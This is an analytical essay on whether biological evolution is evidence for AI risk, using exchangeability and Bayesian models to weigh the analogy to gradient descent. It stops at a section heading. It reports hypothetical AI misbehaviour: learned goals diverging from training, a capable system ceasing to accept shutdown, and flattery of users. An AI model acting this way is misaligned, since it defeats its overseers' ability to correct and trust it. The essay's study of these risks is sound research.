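# Whether evolution, gradient descent and other optimizers can be judged partially exchangeable

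## What is being compared, and what is inferred from it?

Several well-known arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence rest on a comparison between biological evolution and the training of neural networks. Evolution produced humans by favoring whatever helped their ancestors reproduce, yet humans use contraception, and few care how many copies of their genes exist. Training also favors whatever scores well on some measure, so it too may produce systems that pursue something other than a high score. Critics answer that the two processes are too different for evolution to be a guide to training.

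The comparison depends on classing both evolution and gradient descent as optimizers. An optimizer is loosely defined here as a process that repeatedly changes or selects things so that they score higher on some criterion, called its selection criterion. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which gave the argument its modern vocabulary, reserves the word for a system that searches through possibilities using an objective represented explicitly inside it. Natural selection hardly qualifies on that definition, since nothing in nature contains an explicit measure of reproductive success, but the paper still treats it as an optimizer as a first approximation.

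### Natural selection, gradient descent and institutions

Natural selection changes the mix of gene variants in a population. Mutation and recombination supply the variants, and those whose carriers leave more descendants become more common, without anyone scoring them. The criterion is usually called inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* objects to that usage in its title. Selection produces organisms with bodies, instincts and, in some species, brains that learn and plan. A squirrel hoards nuts without knowing that winter is coming, because its ancestors with that urge survived more winters.

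Gradient descent changes the weights of a neural network, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Engineers choose the criterion, usually a measure of error called a loss, or a reward when the network learns by trial and error. In an example from Hanada's *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a color photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers, and training tunes the network to turn such lists into 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat with as little error as possible. At each step, a computer works out how the error would change if each weight were slightly different, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. Nobody designs the inner workings of the resulting network. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, while natural selection works on a compact genome, which then builds a brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine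 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the most prominent proponents of the comparison, point out this difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

In institutional selection, products, working methods, rules and whole organizations change, and people select among them by deciding what to buy, fund, copy or shut down. Those people may want different things, so the criterion is much less definite than a loss function. The result is the set of practices and products that spread, which can include AI models. Hendrycks (2024) argues in *Introduction to ML Safety* that developers copy, modify and imitate models, that models differ in traits which affect how widely people adopt them, and that the conditions for natural selection therefore hold outside biology. A single model can thus be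 a product of both gradient descent and a market, which makes it unclear which of the two is evolution's counterpart. Most of the literature compares evolution to gradient descent, but *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* compares it to the technology economy and the AI research industry as a whole.

### Three predictions that are easy to confuse

An optimizer's product may or may not pursue anything. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself searches for nothing. Plants are more like the cap than the designer. Humans plan, and so have what can be called a learned goal, meaning a goal that the optimizer's product itself pursues and that may differ from the selection criterion. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network of this kind a mesa-optimizer.

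Inner alignment is agreement between a system's learned goal and the criterion used to score it in training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate its failure with an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would earn the same reward in training, so the reward does not distinguish them.

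Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. For example, the agent that seeks red things would still steer reliably through a maze with blue doors, but toward red objects that are not doors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, where the people in charge wrote down the wrong goal. It compares misspecification to a law with a loophole, which people exploit by obeying the law's letter while violating its spirit. Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the specification is perfect.

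The sharp left turn is the hypothesis that an AI's capabilities will suddenly become general and that the methods that kept it aligned will stop working at the same time. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares imagines a company whose systems follow instructions in English, let operators remove them from a game and answer moral questions well. Then one system becomes capable far beyond the situations it trained on. Its training still makes its reasoning more accurate but no longer makes it accept being shut down.

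Any of these can happen without the others. If every door it meets is red, the agent that seeks red things still has the wrong learned goal, so inner alignment has failed, but nothing has misgeneralized. If it meets blue doors, it misgeneralizes, but its abilities have not suddenly increased. And a system might suddenly become much more capable while its old constraints still held, which would be only half of a sharp left turn.

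This confusion appears in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the book's supplement, where Yudkowsky and Soares offer chatbots that flatter their users as a modern counterpart of the squirrel's urge to hoard. But they also write that training often reinforced flattery. If it did, a chatbot with a drive to flatter has learned something close to what its criterion rewarded, and the fault lies mainly in the criterion. That failure is real and may be dangerous, but it is weak evidence that learned goals diverge from selection criteria.

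### The argument from evolution

The proponents' texts, put together, give an argument with six premises.

1. Natural selection and gradient descent belong to one class. Yudkowsky and Soares call them "both optimizers that blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior."
2. Natural selection scored human ancestors by a single criterion. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, describes it as reproductive fitness, "this one thing and nothing else."
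3. The resulting humans do not have that criterion as their goal. "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness," as *AGI Ruin* puts it.
4. The gap opened wide once humans became capable. Our ancestors could not have reasoned about genetic fitness, Soares writes, but people now can, and they still do not eat or have sex for its sake. "Instead, they invent condoms."
5. Nobody has seen another optimizer produce a general intelligence. Human evolution is "the only case we know about."
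6. The causes were general. Yudkowsky expects the same dynamic from "outer optimization loops on the order of both 'natural selection' and 'gradient descent'."

Proponents draw all three predictions from this. On inner alignment, *AGI Ruin* concludes that training hard on an exact loss function does not produce a system that keeps pursuing it. For goal misgeneralization, proponents' favorite example is that a taste for sugar led our ancestors to nutritious food but leads people with modern food technology to eat badly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to diverge from its training target in the same way once it has more intelligence and more options. On the sharp left turn, Yudkowsky writes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

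The evidence for the third prediction is partly separate. Soares points to airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, on which animals had improved slowly until humans with machines far surpassed them. This is evidence of a sudden gain in capability, but it has no bearing on whether anyone's goals matched a criterion. For the part about goals, Yudkowsky relies on the order of events. Farming came some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise and did not break the link between human behavior and reproduction, whereas contraception and the rest of modern technology arrived late and in one burst.

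The argument depends most on premise 6, because the first five describe what happened once and the conclusions concern something that has yet to happen. Yudkowsky supports the premise by arguing that the world corrects false beliefs but not goals. A system that predicts badly gets a bad score and gradient descent corrects it, but a goal that fits the criterion on every training case gets no correction, however badly it would fit elsewhere. Soares argues that many kinds of training will lead a system to reason well, but that nothing pulls the system's goal toward the one its trainers chose. These would be reasons to worry even if humans had never evolved. The more persuasive they are, the more evolution serves as an illustration of a mechanism already argued for, rather than as the single case on which the argument rests.

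A further question is why training should produce a system with a learned goal at all, when a large bundle of reflexes might score just as well. Hubinger and colleagues answer with a toy model that makes no use of biology. Suppose the environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. The optimizer has $P$ bits of optimization to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a system able to do $x$ bits of searching for itself in whatever situation it meets, and must spread what is left over all $N$ situations. Each situation then receives

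$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

As the environment becomes more varied, $N$ grows and the first term shrinks while the second stays the same, so there is more of an advantage in having the system do the work itself. Hubinger and colleagues then give evolution as an example, in which plants have simple built-in responses and animals with nervous systems work out what to do on the spot. The model makes several assumptions that they call questionable, and it addresses only whether a system will do its own searching, not what it will search for.

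Proponents also differ in how much they infer from evolution. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, and offer it as an "evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof. An existence proof shows that an optimizer can produce a mind whose goal differs from the optimizer's, but not how often this happens. Yudkowsky goes much further in *AGI Ruin*, using evolution to make a confident forecast. He anticipates readers who will object that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck than natural selection, and accuses them of preferring data points in which no general intelligence emerged over "our one data point" in which one did.

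Yudkowsky and Soares do not extend this confidence to everything evolution did. They think that a second run of evolution from around the jellyfish stage would almost certainly end differently, and that gradient descent would not reproduce human friendship or honesty even in a simulated hunter-gatherer tribe. They carry over to AI only the coarse result that the learned goal missed the criterion, and do not predict what the goal will be instead. These positions are consistent, since one can be sure that a dart will miss the bullseye without knowing where it will land. So two optimizers could be alike for one prediction and quite unlike for another.

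University teachers still teach the argument. Hanada's lecture notes for third- and fourth-year students at Queen Mary University of London introduce inner alignment using humans as the "famous example," citing contraception and the taste for sweet food. They also compare the problem to a network that has learned to call anything white a dog because that worked on its training pictures. A page from a spring 2026 course at Bucknell University retells the fourth chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which an alien who knows how humans evolved fails to guess that they will like ice cream.

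The opposing thesis, put most bluntly in Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), is that evolution's results had specific causes that AI training lacks. On this view, anyone who understands those causes and sees that they are missing should stop citing evolution in AI forecasts, even as an illustration.

### Exchangeable and partially exchangeable

Both sides accept that natural selection and gradient descent differ. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the pessimist grants this but adds, "I don't think the differences are relevant to the morals I draw." The dispute is about whether the differences are relevant to those conclusions, and statistics has a precise way to state that kind of judgement.

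Suppose someone tosses a coin many times. Most people would say that two heads followed by a tail are exactly as probable as a tail followed by two heads, because only the number of heads matters. For people who judge this way, the tosses are exchangeable, which means that reordering their outcomes leaves the joint probability unchanged. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (Huttegger, 2016) discusses an example from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti that involves two coins that look alike. The order of tosses still does not matter within each coin, but it may matter which coin produced which result, since one could be biased and the other fair. The tosses are then partially exchangeable, which means they are exchangeable within each type (here, each coin) but not across types. Because the coins look alike, a long run of heads from the first is still some reason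 to expect heads from the second.

As Huttegger explains, de Finetti thought that judgements of exchangeability are personal. They draw on what a person already knows about the situation, and logic does not force them on anyone. For example, a doctor who runs a trial with men and women has to decide how far the results for one group bear on the other, and the data from one group alone will not settle it. But de Finetti did demand consistency. A person makes a mistake if they learn from past outcomes by a rule that presupposes exchangeability while denying that the outcomes are exchangeable.

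The people in the AI debate do not frame their dispute in terms of exchangeability, so reading it that way is a reconstruction. Soares writes of a "central analogy," and he described the book's argument the same way on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Pope calls evolution "a very bad reference class" for AI training, a reference class being the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a frequency. In the reconstruction, evolution is the first coin, neural network training is the second, and a case is a single toss, meaning one observed run of an optimizer with a recorded outcome. Yudkowsky treats human evolution almost as if it were a toss of the second coin. Pope thinks he knows why the first coin landed as it did, and he considers its tosses no guide to the second. Hubinger and colleagues need only a weak link between the two coins, enough to make the same result a possibility worth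 preparing for.

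## How much can one kind of optimizer tell us about another?

If evolution is one of de Finetti's coins and neural network training is the other, the argument from evolution depends on how much one toss of evolution's coin should change a forecast for training's coin. Probability theory gives an exact answer once a forecaster has stated their prior beliefs. One toss should change the forecast modestly, even if the forecaster thinks the coins are identical.

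### From exchangeability to an unknown rate

Let $X_i$ be 1 if case number $i$ turns out badly and 0 if it does not. A bad outcome here means that the optimizer's product has a learned goal that misses the selection criterion. Humans will count as one such case for now, although some critics dispute it. The cases are exchangeable when

$$P(X_1=x_1,\dots,X_n=x_n)=P(X_1=x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,X_n=x_{\sigma(n)})$$

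for every reordering $\sigma$ of the numbers from 1 to $n$. An infinite sequence is exchangeable when this holds for each of its finite opening stretches.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. As Fortini and Petrone (2024) point out in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, a forecaster who treated the cases as independent could never learn from them, because the forecast for the next case would be the same whatever had come before. Exchangeable cases can carry information about each other without affecting each other. If someone draws balls from an urn with an unknown mix of two colors and puts each one back, no draw affects the next, but each white ball gives that person more reason to expect another. Similarly, evolution can be evidence about gradient descent without having influenced it.

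De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an infinite sequence of such cases exchangeable must assign probabilities of the form

$$P(X_1=x_1,\dots,X_n=x_n)=\int_0^1 \theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,d\mu(\theta),$$

where $h$ is the number of bad outcomes among the $n$ cases. It is as if somebody had fixed a rate $\theta$ in advance and each case then turned out badly with probability $\theta$, independently of the rest. The rate is the long-run frequency of bad outcomes. The symbol $\mu$ stands for the forecaster's prior, which is the weight they give to each possible rate before seeing any cases.

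If the forecaster gives every rate between 0 and 1 the same weight, the formula reduces to a rule from Laplace. After $h$ bad outcomes in $n$ cases, the probability that the next case turns out badly is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. The forecast starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 if the first case turns out badly.

The theorem gives no reason to prefer that prior to any other. De Castro and Al-Najjar (2009) argue in *A Subjective Foundation of Objective Probability* that exchangeability guarantees that there are rates to be uncertain about "and little else." Two forecasters can agree that a set of cases is exchangeable and still disagree about whether bad outcomes are common.

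The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that a rational person's beliefs about such sequences should be exchangeable. According to Schwarz, Brian Skyrms and Richard Jeffrey respond by relying instead on weaker symmetries such as partial exchangeability. Comparing optimizers requires partial exchangeability anyway.

### A prior over both rates at once

De Finetti allowed any number of types. His examples, which Fortini and Petrone quote, include one coin that two different people toss and tosses at different temperatures. Take two types, evolution ($E$) and training ($T$), and suppose that their cases are partially exchangeable. The theorem then becomes

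$$P=\iint \theta_E^{h_E}(1-\theta_E)^{n_E-h_E}\;\theta_T^{h_T}(1-\theta_T)^{n_T-h_T}\;d\mu(\theta_E,\theta_T).$$

Each type now has its own rate, and the prior covers both rates jointly. Given the two rates, all the cases are independent. Evidence from evolution can therefore change a forecast about training only through how the prior relates the two rates.

If this prior puts all its weight on evolution's rate and training's rate being equal, a case of evolution is exactly as informative as a case of training, and the two types can be treated as one. If the prior is instead a product of separate priors for the two rates, learning evolution's rate wouldn't change the forecaster's beliefs about training's rate, so even a million runs of evolution would be useless for predicting training. Most forecasters are somewhere between these extremes.

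A short calculation gives the size of the effect. For given rates, the chance that one case of evolution and one case of training both turn out badly is $\theta_E\theta_T$. Averaging this over the prior, and dividing by the average chance that the evolution case turns out badly, gives

$$P(X_T=1\mid X_E=1)=\frac{E[\theta_E\theta_T]}{E[\theta_E]}=E[\theta_T]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_E,\theta_T)}{E[\theta_E]}.$$

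The covariance measures how far the two rates rise and fall together in the forecaster's beliefs, which is also how strong the analogy between the optimizers is. A similarity or difference between two optimizers matters to the forecast only if it changes how much the forecaster expects their rates to vary together. The covariance could be negative, for instance if a forecaster thought that engineers would take more care the worse evolution's record looked.

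Fortini and Petrone show that, under a forecaster's own prior, a prediction that uses the other type's cases never has a larger expected squared error than one that ignores them. The expected errors are equal if the types are independent. Pope's advice that forecasters should stop citing evolution therefore makes sense for someone who thinks the rates are unrelated, or who already has so many training cases that evolution could add almost nothing. A forecaster who merely thinks the analogy is weak should instead give evolution a small weight.

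The prior can also reflect how close two types are. Fortini and Petrone describe trials of a cancer treatment at several hospitals. If every hospital gives the same dose, the hospital's name is irrelevant. If the doses differ, a doctor should expect similar success rates where the doses are similar. Someone might likewise order optimizers by a single feature, such as how directly each one sets the inner workings of its product, and expect similar rates from optimizers that are close on that feature. But they would first have to argue that this was the right feature, as dose plainly is in the cancer trials.

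### When there are few cases

De Finetti's theorem is about infinite sequences and can fail for finite ones. *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure* (2026) repeats an example from the statistician Persi Diaconis. Suppose a forecaster is certain that exactly one of two cases will turn out badly but has no idea which. Bad then good is as probable as good then bad, so the cases are exchangeable. But no prior over the rate of bad outcomes can produce these beliefs. The forecaster would have to be sure that the rate is 0 to rule out two bad outcomes, and sure that it is 1 to rule out two good ones.

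*Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman 1980) shows how much of the theorem holds for a finite number of cases. If $n$ cases are exchangeable, beliefs about any $k$ of them are within $2ck/n$ of what some prior over a rate would produce, where $c$ is the number of possible outcomes and the gap is a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. For five cases with two possible outcomes, the bound is $20/n$. If the five belong to a thousand exchangeable cases, the gap is at most 0.02, but if they belong to only twenty, the bound is 1 and guarantees very little. Diaconis and Freedman derived the bound by comparing draws from an urn with and without putting each ball back before the next draw. Putting the balls back makes hardly any difference to five draws from a thousand balls, but a good deal of difference to five draws from twenty.

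For several types, Leonetti (2016) proves in *Finite Partially Exchangeable Laws are Signed Mixtures of Product Laws* that an exact formula like de Finetti's still holds, but some of its weights may be negative. Negative weights cannot be degrees of belief about rates. Leonetti also gives necessary conditions for the weights to form a genuine prior. One is that seeing an outcome never makes the same outcome less likely in the next case of that type. Diaconis's pair violates this condition because one bad outcome makes a second impossible.

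The theorem therefore requires a large supply of possible cases, even if few of them have happened. This requirement is easy to meet for training, because engineers can repeat a run as often as they can afford. It is harder to meet for evolution. Earth has had one species with human-level intelligence, so a forecaster who speaks of evolution's rate has to imagine reruns of life's history, or life on other planets, and judge those cases exchangeable with the human one. Yudkowsky and Soares reason this way when they ask what a second run from the jellyfish stage would produce.

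### One bad outcome from evolution

Suppose a forecaster believes with probability $\pi$ that evolution and training share a single rate, and otherwise that each has its own rate, unrelated to the other's. At the start, they consider every value of each rate equally likely. On the tray, a fraction $\pi$ of the sand lies evenly along the diagonal and the rest covers the whole square evenly.

The human case comes in, and it is bad. If the rate is shared, this counts like a training case, and Laplace's rule puts the probability of a bad outcome in training at 2/3. If the rates are separate, the probability stays at 1/2. The forecast is the weighted average:

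$$\pi\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}+(1-\pi)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{\pi}{6}.$$

A forecaster who starts at $\pi=0.2$ moves from 0.50 to 0.53, and one who starts at $\pi=0.8$ moves to 0.63. Even a forecaster who is certain that the rates are the same ($\pi=1$) would reach only 0.67. Yudkowsky's forecast is far more confident than that. With $\pi=1$ and a uniform prior, a forecaster would need 18 bad outcomes from evolution and no good ones to reach 95 percent. His confidence must therefore come mostly from something other than the evidence from evolution, such as his argument that the world corrects false beliefs but not goals.

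The uniform prior matters too, because a bad outcome is more informative to someone who did not expect it. Let $\pi=1$, and suppose that a forecaster's prior beliefs carry as much weight as ten earlier cases. If they expected bad outcomes nine times in ten, the human case raises their probability of a bad outcome from 0.90 to 0.91. The same case raises it from 0.10 to 0.18 if they expected bad outcomes one time in ten.

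The effect is larger for someone who suspects that bad outcomes never happen. If they give probability 0.5 to a rate of exactly zero and spread the rest uniformly, then at $\pi=0.2$ the human case raises their forecast for training from 0.25 to 0.33 and lowers their credence that training cannot go wrong in this way from 0.5 to 0.4. With the uniform prior, the same $\pi$ raised the forecast by only three percentage points. This larger update fairly represents the existence proof that Hubinger and colleagues see in evolution.

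With uniform priors, the human case does not change $\pi$. A shared rate and separate rates both gave a bad outcome in evolution a probability of 1/2, so the outcome favors neither. More evidence about evolution alone would not change $\pi$ either. If biologists could observe a thousand other planets and found the same bad outcome on every one, a forecaster with $\pi=0.2$ would be nearly certain that evolution leads to that outcome. They would still put the probability of a bad outcome from training at just under 0.60, because they would have learned nothing about whether training shares evolution's rate.

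Only outcomes from both types can move $\pi$. Start at 0.5 and add a single training case. A shared rate gives two bad outcomes a probability of 1/3, and separate rates give them 1/4, so if training also turns out badly,

$$\pi=\frac{1/3}{1/3+1/4}=\frac{4}{7}\approx 0.57.$$

If training turns out well, the corresponding probabilities are 1/6 and 1/4, and $\pi$ falls to 0.40.

Now suppose there are twenty training cases and four turned out badly. A forecaster who had never heard of evolution would predict $5/22\approx 0.227$ for the next one. If the rate is shared, evolution's case joins the pile, which makes five bad outcomes in 21 and a prediction of $6/23\approx 0.261$. Meanwhile $\pi$ has dropped. Judging by the training cases, a shared rate would have made evolution's bad outcome only 5/22 likely, against 1/2 with separate rates. The odds on a shared rate therefore fall from 1 to 10/22,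 which takes $\pi$ from 0.5 to 0.3125. The forecast is

$$0.3125\times 0.2609+0.6875\times 0.2273\approx 0.238.$$

So evolution adds about one percentage point. The table shows what happens with more or fewer training cases, again starting from $\pi=0.5$.

| Training cases | Bad outcomes among them | Forecast without evolution | Forecast with evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.583 |
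| 5 | 1 | 0.286 | 0.318 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.227 | 0.238 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.203 | 0.204 |

The analogy fades mainly because evolution is useful only as a clue to training's rate, and training cases are a much better clue. With $n$ training cases, $h$ of them bad, the shared-rate prediction exceeds the separate-rate prediction by

$$\frac{n-h+1}{(n+2)(n+3)},$$

which is 1/6 when there are no training cases and then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. The drop in $\pi$ speeds this up, but the analogy would fade without it. Fortini and Petrone give the general result: as the cases of one type accumulate, forecasts that use the other types and forecasts that ignore them come to agree.

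All of this assumes that the training cases belong to the same type as the case the forecaster wants to predict. Yudkowsky in effect denies this when he complains about data points in which no general intelligence emerged. If training a general intelligence is a type of its own, that type has no cases yet, and evolution keeps its full $\pi/6$. De Finetti noted that when every prediction concerns a new type, all the information is indirect. But then the twenty existing cases are indirect evidence too, and the forecaster needs to judge how strongly their rate is tied to the new type's.

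### A rule under which the analogy lasts

Huttegger proposes a different rule, in which the influence of one type on the other is a constant. In his rule, the probability that the next training case has a given outcome is

$$\frac{n_1+\beta n_2+\alpha}{N_1+\beta N_2+\sum\alpha}.$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ count how often that outcome has occurred in training and in evolution, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the total numbers of cases of each. The weight $\alpha$ reflects how likely the outcome seemed at the start, and $\sum\alpha$ is the sum of these weights over all possible outcomes. Each case of evolution counts as $\beta$ of a training case. A similar formula, with its own constant, covers forecasts about evolution, so the influence can be stronger in one direction than the other.

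An urn model produces the same numbers. Each type of optimizer has an urn of balls labeled with outcomes. After each draw, the ball is returned to its urn along with another of the same label. If the draw was from evolution's urn, a ball of that label with weight $\beta$ is also added to training's urn. These additions stay the same size however many draws have already been made.

Suppose that $\beta=1/2$, that both types keep supplying cases in equal numbers, and that the outcome occurs in every case of evolution but in only a fifth of training cases. The forecast for training then settles at

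$$\frac{0.2+0.5\times 1}{1+0.5}\approx 0.47,$$

and stays there, however long training goes on producing the outcome only a fifth of the time. This violates a principle known as Reichenbach's axiom, which requires forecasts to converge on the observed frequency. Earlier writers criticized similar rules on this ground. Huttegger replies that the axiom is wrong for situations in which the types really do remain dependent on each other, since a sensible forecaster would go on using a dependence that they knew about.

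He derives the rule from a set of assumptions, all of which a forecaster has to accept:

- Swapping the outcomes of two neighboring cases of the same type leaves the probability unchanged. So does swapping two outcomes of one type with a case of the other type between them, as long as the outcome in between differs from both.
- The forecast for an outcome depends only on the outcome, the type, how often that outcome has occurred in each type, and how many cases of each type there have been.
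- Every finite sequence of types and outcomes has some chance of occurring.
- Knowing which types come later does not help to predict the next outcome.
- Cases within a type are not independent, and there are at least three possible outcomes.

The requirement of three outcomes is easy to meet here, since an optimizer's product may have no learned goal, a goal that matches the criterion, or a goal that doesn't. The assumption about later types is harder to accept, and Huttegger calls it a significant restriction. For example, if developers tend to drop a training method after a failure, learning that they used it again suggests that the last run went well.

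The assumption about swaps has to be weaker than partial exchangeability, because partial exchangeability does not in general permit a constant $\beta$. For example, suppose that each of the three outcomes has a starting weight of 1, the influence in both directions is 1/2, and evolution has already produced one goal that missed. The next three cases are a training run, another case of evolution and another training run. Under Huttegger's rule, the sequence match, miss, miss has a probability of 0.051, while miss, miss, match has a probability of 0.048. Partial exchangeability would require these probabilities to be equal, because the sequences differ only in the order of the two training outcomes.

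Huttegger's examples suggest when a lasting influence is reasonable. In medical trials with men and women, environmental factors may keep affecting both groups for as long as the trials last. It is hard to find anything that acts this way on both human evolution and current training runs. They share fixed features, such as blind adjustment toward a criterion, and a joint prior over their rates can express that. An analogy whose influence fades therefore fits the comparison better. The choice matters less in practice, because there will only ever be one human case. The term $\beta n_2$ therefore never exceeds $\beta$, and a large number of training cases would outweigh evolution under Huttegger's rule too.

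### Why two or three types are too few

A forecaster needs a value for $\pi$ or $\beta$, and it would be convenient to estimate it from data. Statisticians do something like this with hierarchical models, which treat the rates or effects of several groups as draws from a common distribution and estimate that distribution's spread. If the spread is small, the model pulls the groups' estimates strongly toward a shared average, whereas if it is large, each estimate depends mostly on that group's own data. The spread therefore plays the role of $\pi$, with a small spread corresponding to a high $\pi$.

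We estimate the spread from the differences between groups, and two groups give us only one difference. A ten-point gap could easily arise whether the typical spread is 5 or 50. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) examines this problem. If the analyst gives every possible spread equal weight and has only one or two groups, the calculation breaks down and in effect returns an infinite spread, so data from one group don't inform the estimate for another. The calculation needs at least three groups to give a usable answer.

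Gelman analyzed experiments on coaching for the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American exam then scored from 200 to 800. Using a flat prior and data from eight schools, he found that the spread between schools was probably less than about 20 points. When he used only three of the schools, the result had an extremely long tail of spreads too large to be believable. He then added outside knowledge through a prior that made very large spreads unlikely, since anything much above 100 points was unrealistic for this exam. He expects the flat prior to work well in general unless there are fewer than about five groups. Another popular prior, which analysts regarded as neutral, largely determined the answer even with eight schools.

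Evolution and training make two groups, and institutions might be a third. More cases within each group would not solve the problem, because the spread is how much rates vary between kinds of optimizer. A million training runs would establish training's rate very precisely, but they would still provide only one rate for estimating that spread.

This limit also applies to the two-type example, even though $\pi$ moved when outcomes came in from both sides. With enough outcomes, the forecaster would learn whether evolution and training share a rate, but by then they would also know training's rate and would no longer need evolution to estimate it. Earlier on, it would help to know how often pairs of optimizers turn out alike, but one pair provides very little evidence about that.

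Researchers who run drug trials face the same problem in practice. In a basket trial, doctors test one drug on patients with several diseases that share a genetic feature, and each disease, or basket, may have only a few patients. Pooling all the patients assumes that the drug works equally well for every disease, while analyzing each basket separately wastes information. Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015) proposed a compromise in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*. Each basket belongs with some probability to a set of baskets with similar response rates, and is otherwise treated separately. This helps protect the estimate for an unusual basket, which an ordinary hierarchical model might pull too far toward the others. The shared rate in the two-type example is an extreme form of this design. As *How to add baskets to an ongoing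 basket trial with information borrowing* explains, borrowing between baskets approaches complete pooling as the spread among the similar ones goes to zero.

Neuenschwander and colleagues' model worked well in trials with three and four groups, but they warn that choosing the priors takes a good understanding of the context. Researchers seldom have strong evidence about $\pi$, the probability that a group belongs with the others. According to *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, the usual advice is to set it to 0.5 for every group, or basket, before the trial, and the data then change it only to some degree. Setting $\pi$ to 0.5 for evolution and training would likewise reflect a lack of evidence about how alike they are. Doctors in a basket trial at least know that their patients share a genetic feature that the drug is meant to target.

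Estimating the probability well takes many pairs. *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials* considers drugs that doctors have tested in one population and now want to give to another. Each of several compounds has a pair of curves relating dose to toxicity, one for each population. The model treats the probability that the two curves in a pair come from the same distribution as unknown, and estimates it from all the compounds together. The equivalent for AI would be a collection of many pairs of optimizers with known outcomes on both sides, which a forecaster could use to count how often the members of a pair agreed. No such collection exists for general intelligence, because the only relevant pair still lacks an outcome on one side.

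Without it, $\pi$ has to rest on an argument about how the processes work. Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1993) regard judgements of similarity as more basic than judgements of probability. In *Exchangeability and Data Analysis*, they ask how far such judgements can rest on data and how far they must rest on "pure faith." An argument about mechanisms is better than faith because critics can examine its steps, but it will not give a precise value for $\pi$.

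A judgment of partial exchangeability may also give different numbers for different predictions. *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* covers trials that measure both how well a drug works and how toxic it is. Earlier models assumed that a group resembled the others in both respects or in neither. The new model has four probabilities, which add up to one: that the group is similar in both, in toxicity only, in effectiveness only, or in neither. A forecaster who compares evolution with training also needs to judge similarity separately for each prediction, since the two processes might share a rate of producing learned goals that miss the criterion but have unrelated rates of sudden gains in capability.

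## What counts as a case, and did evolution fail?

The calculations so far assumed that evolution supplies one case and that this case turned out badly. People dispute both assumptions, and the forecasts depend heavily on them. Even a forecaster who is sure that the two rates are the same would need 18 cases that turned out badly to reach 95 percent. There is only one case if we count the human species as a whole, but if we count each human drive separately, anyone could easily list 18 that misfire in modern life.

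### Species, lineages, drives and genes

Exchangeability is a judgement about a list of cases with recorded outcomes, so someone has to decide what goes on the list. For evolution, at least four things could count as a case.

If a case is a species with human-level intelligence, there is only one, and humans may be the reason there isn't a second. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that people caused mass extinctions as their technology advanced, outlasted every other hominid and now occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. The lack of a second case is therefore poor evidence that human-level intelligence rarely evolves, but it leaves forecasters with a single outcome.

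Counting lineages of animals that learn gives a longer list. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, though their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants are also highly intelligent, and their lineages split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago. These cases are useful for studying how easily intelligence evolves, but much less useful for studying goals. An octopus can't form the idea of genetic fitness, so it could not have had fitness as a goal, and we learn little from its failure to do so about minds that can understand what shaped them.

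Each evolved drive could also be a case. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* treats the taste for sweet food as one such drive, fitted to a world without cheap chocolate. A commenter on Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) argues more generally that brains track things that used to go along with fitness, such as food, mates, territory and kin, rather than fitness itself. For each drive, someone could record whether it still serves reproduction in new conditions.

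That would be evidence about goal misgeneralization only if the list were fair. People who argue from evolution tend to pick drives that have misfired, but the list should also include drives like thirst and the fear of heights, which still do roughly what they always did. We also can't infer from a misfiring taste for sugar what a creature with dozens of drives will pursue once it can reason about all of them.

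Genes are the most numerous unit, but a gene pursues nothing, so it has no learned goal to record.

| Unit | Number of cases | What the outcome can record |
|---|---|---|
| Species with general intelligence | One | Whether its goals match the criterion, and how its abilities arose |
| Lineage of animals that learn | Many | How far intelligence developed |
| Evolved drive | Many | Whether the drive still serves reproduction in new conditions |
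| Gene | Very many | Whether the gene spread |

Evolution thus offers one case of general intelligence and many cases of proxy drives.

### Why many related cases count as few

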